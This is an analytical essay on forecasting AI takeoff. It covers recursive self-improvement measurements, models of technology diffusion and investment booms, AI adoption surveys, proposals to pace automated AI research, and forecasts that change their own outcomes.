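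A narrow loop may also be temporary. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. If AI cuts the cost of the first process by 90%, the total falls from 100 to 55. Making that process free would save only another 5. Some improvements also have obvious limits. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and his co-authors call the result a growth spurt, in which the loop passes the threshold for a while, then drops below it unless AI learns to improve the remaining parts. Burtsev's model produces similar bursts when a research approach nears its limit.

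Critics doubt that AI has gone beyond narrow capabilities. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with automatically checkable answers, which are the tasks developers now train models on. He describes a 2026 study in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind their own unpublished papers and graded the agents' work. The agents could set up experiments but did not use feedback well or notice when an approach had failed and they needed to start again.

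Salvaggio is right that METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, as METR itself states. But a lot of AI research is also well specified, so this limit doesn't show that the loop is weak. For example, making training code run faster has a clear measure of success. The study is stronger evidence against AI finding a new architecture or training method by itself, and without new methods a growth spurt would eventually end.

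### What companies would have to measure

The table matches the quantities that Burtsev recommends measuring to records that an AI company keeps or could easily start keeping. The last row is for his network model.

| Quantity | Records that would measure it |
|---|---|
| How much better AI speeds up research | Output of similar projects that use the newest and the previous model |
| Share of the gain that reaches the next model | How many AI-proposed changes pass testing and end up in a trained model |
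| How fast research gets harder | Training compute of each model, and spending on staff, experiments and AI agents |
| Length of a cycle | Date on which each model became available to the company's staff |
| Gains from other companies | Methods in each new model that came from outside |

Internal release dates are especially useful because a model can help build its successor months before its own public release, or without ever being released publicly. METR had these dates for Anthropic. An outsider without them would estimate the length of a cycle from public launches, and the estimate could be badly wrong.

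Companies have begun to publish some of the other figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first measure is easy to confuse with the middle term of Cunningham's condition, which is how much research output changes when the model improves. AI's share of the work could rise from 80% to 90% while research hardly sped up, if the remaining 10% was what held it back.

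OpenAI and Anthropic have also published how the loss of their models has fallen over time. These figures, combined with the compute used for each model, would give a direct estimate of algorithmic progress in the first stage of training. The estimate would miss progress in the second stage, reinforcement learning, because Kaplan's measure of loss applies to models before that stage.

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is the hardest quantity to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of each, which is expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. They might answer 1.2, 1.5 and 2. If the two inputs could replace each other as easily as in the Cobb-Douglas form, doubling both would give 1.2 × 1.5,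 or 1.8. The higher answer means that each input limits the gains from adding more of the other. Managers may be no better at judging this than developers were at judging their own speed, so a company should check a few of the answers by experiment.

Even if each of the three terms in Cunningham's condition had an independent error of only 20%, their product would have an error of about 35%, so the true strength could be above 1 when the measured strength was 0.8. A company would also have to repeat the estimate for every new model, because the response of research to better AI has been rising.

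## Adoption, investment cycles and institutional response

An AI company depends on outsiders, however strong its research loop is. Customers and investors pay for its chips, towns decide whether it can build data centres, and governments can restrict its training runs. Growth models leave out most of these decisions, but complexity researchers have models of how technologies spread, how investors overinvest and how crowds react to forecasts.

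### Three accounts of how technology spreads

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published what became the standard curve for the spread of a new product. Let F be the share of eventual users who have adopted it so far. Then:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p is the rate at which people adopt on their own, and q measures how strongly they imitate earlier users. With p at 0.02 and q at 0.4 a year, 2% have adopted after one year, 25% after five and 76% after ten. Adoption speeds up until about the seventh year, then slows as fewer non-users remain.

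The Bass curve predicts a smooth S-shape for AI adoption, but the forecaster has to supply its ceiling, the share of businesses that eventually adopt. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's chart of official survey data, puts the share of American businesses using AI at 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The curves below assume that all adoption comes from imitation (p = 0) and pass exactly through both figures.

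| Share of businesses that will ever use AI | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 33% | 40% | 48% |
| 100% | 35% | 47% | 80% |

The ceiling may also move, because better models suit more businesses.

In threshold models, people adopt only after enough others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in thresholds can greatly change the outcome. Suppose that one firm in a town of 100 adopts AI whatever the others do, another adopts once one firm has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 firms end up adopting AI. If the firm that needed one earlier adopter needs two instead, only the first firm ever adopts, although the average threshold has hardly changed.

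Firms may also decide whether to adopt a technology by looking only at their own contacts. If each firm waits until half its contacts have adopted, a firm with two contacts needs one adopter among them, while a firm with twenty needs ten, so extra links can slow adoption. For AI, these models predict either long stalls and sudden rushes, or adoption that spreads throughout one industry but not beyond it. Survey data on only whether firms use AI isn't enough to predict which pattern will occur.

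Brian Arthur studied how increasing returns affect which technology wins. Suppose two AI assistants, A and B, compete for customers who arrive in random order. Half the customers prefer A by 5 points and half prefer B by the same margin, and each customer a product already has adds 1 point to its value. Once A is six customers ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never makes another sale. On average, one product locks in its lead after 36 customers. Either can win, and knowing everyone's tastes would not help predict which.

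Lock-in of this kind requires that a product improve as more people use it, or that switching be hard or expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI used open-source models. But it also reports large recent gains for open models on low-cost platforms that serve heavy users, so these users don't seem to be locked in. Chips are a stronger candidate for lock-in. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors at around 94%, though a share that large could reflect a better product rather than an early accident.

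Lock-in could keep the industry on one research approach after the improvements run out, which in Burtsev's model would end a burst of growth. Lock-in would not by itself make AI progress faster or slower.

### A model of booms and busts

In all three accounts the technology stays the same while people take it up. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model technologies that raise one another's ceilings, then add investors. ("AI winter" is the usual name for a collapse in funding and interest, like the one in the 1980s.) Each technology has a level y, which can stand for performance, production or demand, and a ceiling u:

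dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u)

du/dt = σ × (combined lead of its neighbours over y, or zero if they are not ahead)

The growth rate r sets how fast a technology approaches its ceiling, and the diffusion rate σ sets how much the technology gains from related ones. In the simulations, each of the ten technologies is linked to about five others.

Fast growth with slow diffusion made the simulated technologies stagnate earlier and at a lower level. Suppose two technologies start at 10 and 1, both with a ceiling of 100, and the diffusion rate σ is 0.01. The weaker one's ceiling rises only while it lags behind the other. With a growth rate r of 0.01, the gap lasts long enough to raise that ceiling by about 230. With r at 0.1, both approach their ceilings ten times faster, so the increase is only about 23. These figures ignore the extra growth that a higher ceiling allows. Roman and Bertolotti compare the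 fast case to private AI companies that share little, and the slow case to universities. The result depends on their assumption that a technology gains only from those ahead of it, whereas in recombination models any pair might produce something new.

The market part of the model tracks supply, demand and investment:

- change in supply = b × investment − d × supply
- change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand/u) − α × supply × demand
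- change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

Investors respond to current sales, but their money increases supply only after a delay. When unmet demand is high, sales rise and investment follows. The new supply then uses up demand faster than demand recovers, so sales fall, investment falls with them, and supply shrinks until demand has built up again.

This market has a reproduction number, although Roman and Bertolotti don't use the term. When no demand has yet been met, one unit of supply attracts enough investment over its lifetime to create αbu/(cd) new units. At the paper's baseline values (b = 0.025, c = d = 0.05, u = 100), this number is 1 when α is 0.001, which is the paper's threshold for the market to exist. The second threshold, at α of about 0.005, corresponds to a reproduction number of about 5. The market settles down between the two thresholds and cycles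 indefinitely above the second.

Since u is part of this number, a growing market becomes less stable. In the combined model, with α at 0.001 and a reproduction number that starts at 1, the simulation settles if σ is 0.001 but goes through chaotic booms and busts if σ is 0.005. Faster diffusion raises the ceilings, and the formula for a single market suggests that cycles begin once a ceiling is about five times its starting value. Investors can therefore cause a crash by reacting to sales in a bigger market just as they did in a smaller one. Later booms are generally larger, and demand eventually collapses to zero. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the links become chaotic at lower values of α and σ.

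Chaos means that small differences grow. Roman and Bertolotti ran the model twice with starting demand that differed by 0.01, and the gap between the runs grew at a rate of about 0.001 per unit of time, or 2.7-fold every 1,000 units. Near the threshold, a single market takes roughly 450 units to complete a cycle, so a forecaster who knew every parameter could probably forecast several cycles ahead. But nobody knows the parameters for AI, and the model's time units don't correspond to months or years.

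Roman and Bertolotti compared their curves by eye with records of microprocessor performance, the growth of language models, and 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs, digital certificates of ownership) between June 2017 and April 2021. Chip clock speeds levelled off and progress resumed through multiple cores, much as a stalled technology in the model gets a higher ceiling. NFT trading had sharp spikes and drops like those in the model's chaotic runs. But Roman and Bertolotti chose their parameters to illustrate types of behaviour, reported no measure of fit, and did not test the model's predictions on held-back data. The NFT record also stops before that market's later peak and collapse, which would have been a good test.

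Roman and Bertolotti describe the model as "not predictive in a temporal sense" and call a new AI winter plausible but not inevitable. Their advice to spread knowledge more widely is harder to derive from the model than they suggest, because diffusion prevents stagnation in the version without investors but causes crashes when investors are included. Open standards would make the market calmer only if the benefit of weaker hubs outweighed the harm from faster diffusion.

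### The investment boom and the adoption surveys

The conditions for such a cycle exist. Carollo and colleagues document a sharp rise in data-centre investment, driven partly by expected demand, and find that it has raised prices for memory chips and other inputs enough to affect headline inflation. NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) found that American business economists were giving more attention to the financial risks of funding this investment.

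Storm argued in December 2025 that the AI boom was a bubble. He wrote that more than $5 trillion of planned spending over five years could not pay off, and that companies would have to borrow heavily against chips that might be obsolete within two or three years. He also pointed to share prices at over 40 times average earnings. That ratio has passed 30 only six times since 1871, and share prices fell by between 20% and 89% after the five earlier occasions. But the ratio is a poor guide to when a crash will come. It had already been above 30 for almost two years when Storm wrote, and Salvaggio notes that nearly a year later Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. The acceleration METR measured in 2026 also counts against Storm's claim that larger models had stopped bringing fundamental improvement, though his points about debt and revenue don't depend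 on that claim.

An investment bust would slow AI research but not necessarily stop it. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a two-year halt in that growth would leave it 16 to 25 times below trend. Companies would still have their existing chips, however, and could keep improving algorithms.

Whether revenue catches up with investment depends on adoption, and the surveys disagree widely about that.

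| Survey | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, AI used to produce goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% of firms |
| Same question | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| Census Bureau, AI used in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment |
| Same question, firms with 250 or more staff | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Executives in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% of firms |
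| US workers, use of generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |

The early Census figures come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the weighted one comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper. The figure for workers, up from 33% in August 2024, comes from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) charts the two versions of the wording separately and shows that the change between them caused much of the apparent jump in late 2025. Under the new wording, use has climbed fairly steadily in firms of every size. The U.S. Census Bureau had put use between 17% and 20% from December to May in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

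A steady climb fits a Bass curve better than a sudden cascade, but it doesn't rule out thresholds, because the average across industries can rise smoothly if they tip at different times. A better test would follow linked firms and check whether a company adopts AI soon after its suppliers or rivals do. Roman and Bertolotti cite one epidemic-style study along these lines, of more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Such studies have to separate imitation from common causes, since similar firms may adopt a product at the same time simply because it suits them all.

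Businesses have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well over short periods. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* describes a study that found an average error of at most two percentage points six months ahead. An error of that size matters more when 4% of firms use AI than when 20% do. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14%. Adoption later exceeded expectations for a while, then matched them closely.

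AI has so far changed little in most firms. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90% reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on productivity. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees in the United States expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

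In Census Bureau figures cited by Tabarrok, 95.7% of firms reported in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, compared with 94.6% two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Companies credit AI for productivity more often when they talk to investors, as the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes, but the effect is not clear in aggregate data.

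These surveys are good evidence against an economic takeoff before 2026. They provide little evidence about the year since, because the executives answered by January, before the release of the models that METR later found to be much stronger. The adoption rate also doesn't measure how much each firm relies on AI. In a takeoff, the same 25% of firms could go from using AI for an hour a week to using it for most of their work, and the adoption rate would not change.

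### Slow diffusion and fast research

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to stay gradual even if its capabilities keep rising fast. *Lab vs. Life* sets out their four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms choose to use them, and organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage limits how fast the process can go. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, because the obstacle was institutional and better technology did not remove it.

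They apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. Many limits on what an AI system can achieve lie outside it, so they think it can't remove them by improving its own design. No single benchmark result would refute this argument, and they tell readers not to become more confident in it after a disappointing model or less confident after an impressive one. This also makes their position hard to test with capability data. The speed of adoption is a fairer test, and surveys up to early 2026 support them on it.

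AI research could accelerate before the rest of the economy adopts much AI. An AI company invents the model, builds the tools, uses them and can reorganise its own work, all without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. In September 2026 a group including an Anthropic co-founder, OpenAI's chief scientist and Geoffrey Hinton argued that automated research could fit a year's advances into weeks. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports their estimate that one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top researchers. The group also said that limited compute, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs might prevent this.

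METR found that Anthropic's pace of research had doubled by October 2026, when about a quarter of American firms used AI at all. This partly supports the reply, since research sped up ahead of adoption. But a doubled pace is much slower than a year's progress in weeks, and most of the obstacles on the group's list are inside the laboratory, which Narayanan and Kapoor's stages cover least.

Slow adoption can still affect an AI laboratory by reducing its budget. Suppose a company spends 100 a year on chips and earns 40 from customers, while investors supply the other 60 because they expect revenue to catch up. If adoption takes two years longer than investors expected and they withdraw, the company's spending falls by 60%, even though its models are as good as before. Research becomes more dependent on investors' willingness to wait as it gets further ahead of adoption.

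### Institutions as part of the system

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can misuse AI without going through the slow changes an organisation must make to adopt it. Accidents and attacks may therefore provoke a political reaction from governments and the public before AI is widely adopted, while its economic effects are still small.

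By March 2025 Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition to data centres, had counted $18 billion of American projects blocked amid such opposition and another $46 billion delayed. Together these amount to little more than 1% of the $5 trillion of planned spending that Storm cites. Residents may have stopped a cancelled project, but the grid may instead have had no power to spare, or the developer may have lost faith in demand. A company that loses one site can also often build at another. Takeoff depends on how much computing power arrives late, and a list of cancellations doesn't show that.

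Other responses target the automation of AI research. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

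In Burtsev's terms, the wait lengthens the feedback delay without changing the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 1.5, adding 60 to 90 days to a six-month cycle would lower the limit on a lead's growth rate from 0.81 a year to between 0.61 and 0.54. Growth would still compound, but the limit would be only about two-thirds to three-quarters as high.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing established companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued more broadly against extraordinary interventions, meaning restrictions that act on harms before they happen, fall on companies that did not cause them, or bypass normal lawmaking. They argue that limits on who can have dangerous capabilities would erode, because rivals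 can match the leading models within months and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Amodei's plan meets their first two criteria but not the third, since it would go through legislation. Kapoor and Narayanan rank testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary interventions.

Rivalry makes the outcome sensitive to small differences in individual thresholds, as Granovetter described. Suppose one developer would wait whatever the others did, a second would wait if one other did, a third if two others did, and a fourth if all three others did. All four end up waiting. If the second developer instead requires two others to wait, only the first waits, and it may soon give up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, which suggests they are willing but doesn't show what each would do if a competitor refused.

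Politics can distort measurements of AI adoption. Willison found that an executive order led the Census Bureau to start asking firms, from 19 October 2026, about their use of "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. If the next figures jump or drop, analysts will have to work out how much of the change is due to the new wording.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

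A forecast of takeoff helps bring takeoff about when it persuades investors to buy chips, and may help prevent it when it persuades a government to restrict training. Suppose that chip spending would grow 20% a year if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point of growth because investors act on it. A forecast of 20% then produces growth of 30%, a forecast of 30% produces 35%, and the only forecast that comes true is 40%. If regulators respond instead of investors, and each point in the forecast lowers growth by half a point, the correct forecast is about 13%. If both groups respond with equal strength, the correct forecast is 20%.

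A forecaster can, at least in principle, allow for people's reactions to a forecast. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist if those reactions change smoothly with the forecast. To find it, the forecaster needs to know how strong the reactions are. When they are strong enough, revising the forecast after each miss can make it less accurate. For example, if the outcome would be 20% without a forecast, and regulators lowered it by one and a half points for each point forecast, a forecast of 8% would come true. But a forecaster who started at 20% and changed the forecast to match each result would go to −10%, then 35%, and get further away every time.

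In 1994, Arthur simulated a hundred people who decide each week whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if no more than 60 turn up. If everyone believes a forecast of low attendance, everyone goes and the forecast is wrong. Each simulated person had several rules of thumb for predicting attendance and used whichever had worked best lately. Attendance averaged about 60 but kept fluctuating, so the model predicts the average well but a particular week badly.

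A growth model with fixed parameters can't represent how markets and politics react to a forecast of takeoff, because the share of output invested, the length of a research cycle and the compute available stay as the modeller set them, whatever anyone predicts. Fitting those parameters to past data doesn't help if the data include no reaction to a credible forecast of takeoff. Complexity models can include reactions from both markets and politics, but they rarely establish which is stronger, and the evidence on that is thin. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects.

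Reactions by governments and investors also make forecasts harder to score. If someone predicts a takeoff by 2029 and none comes after a law lengthens every research cycle, the forecast may have been wrong from the start, or it might have come true without the law. Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing separate estimates of progress if chip spending continues on trend, if investment halves, and if developers must wait 90 days between models. Critics could then judge the estimate for whichever case occurred.
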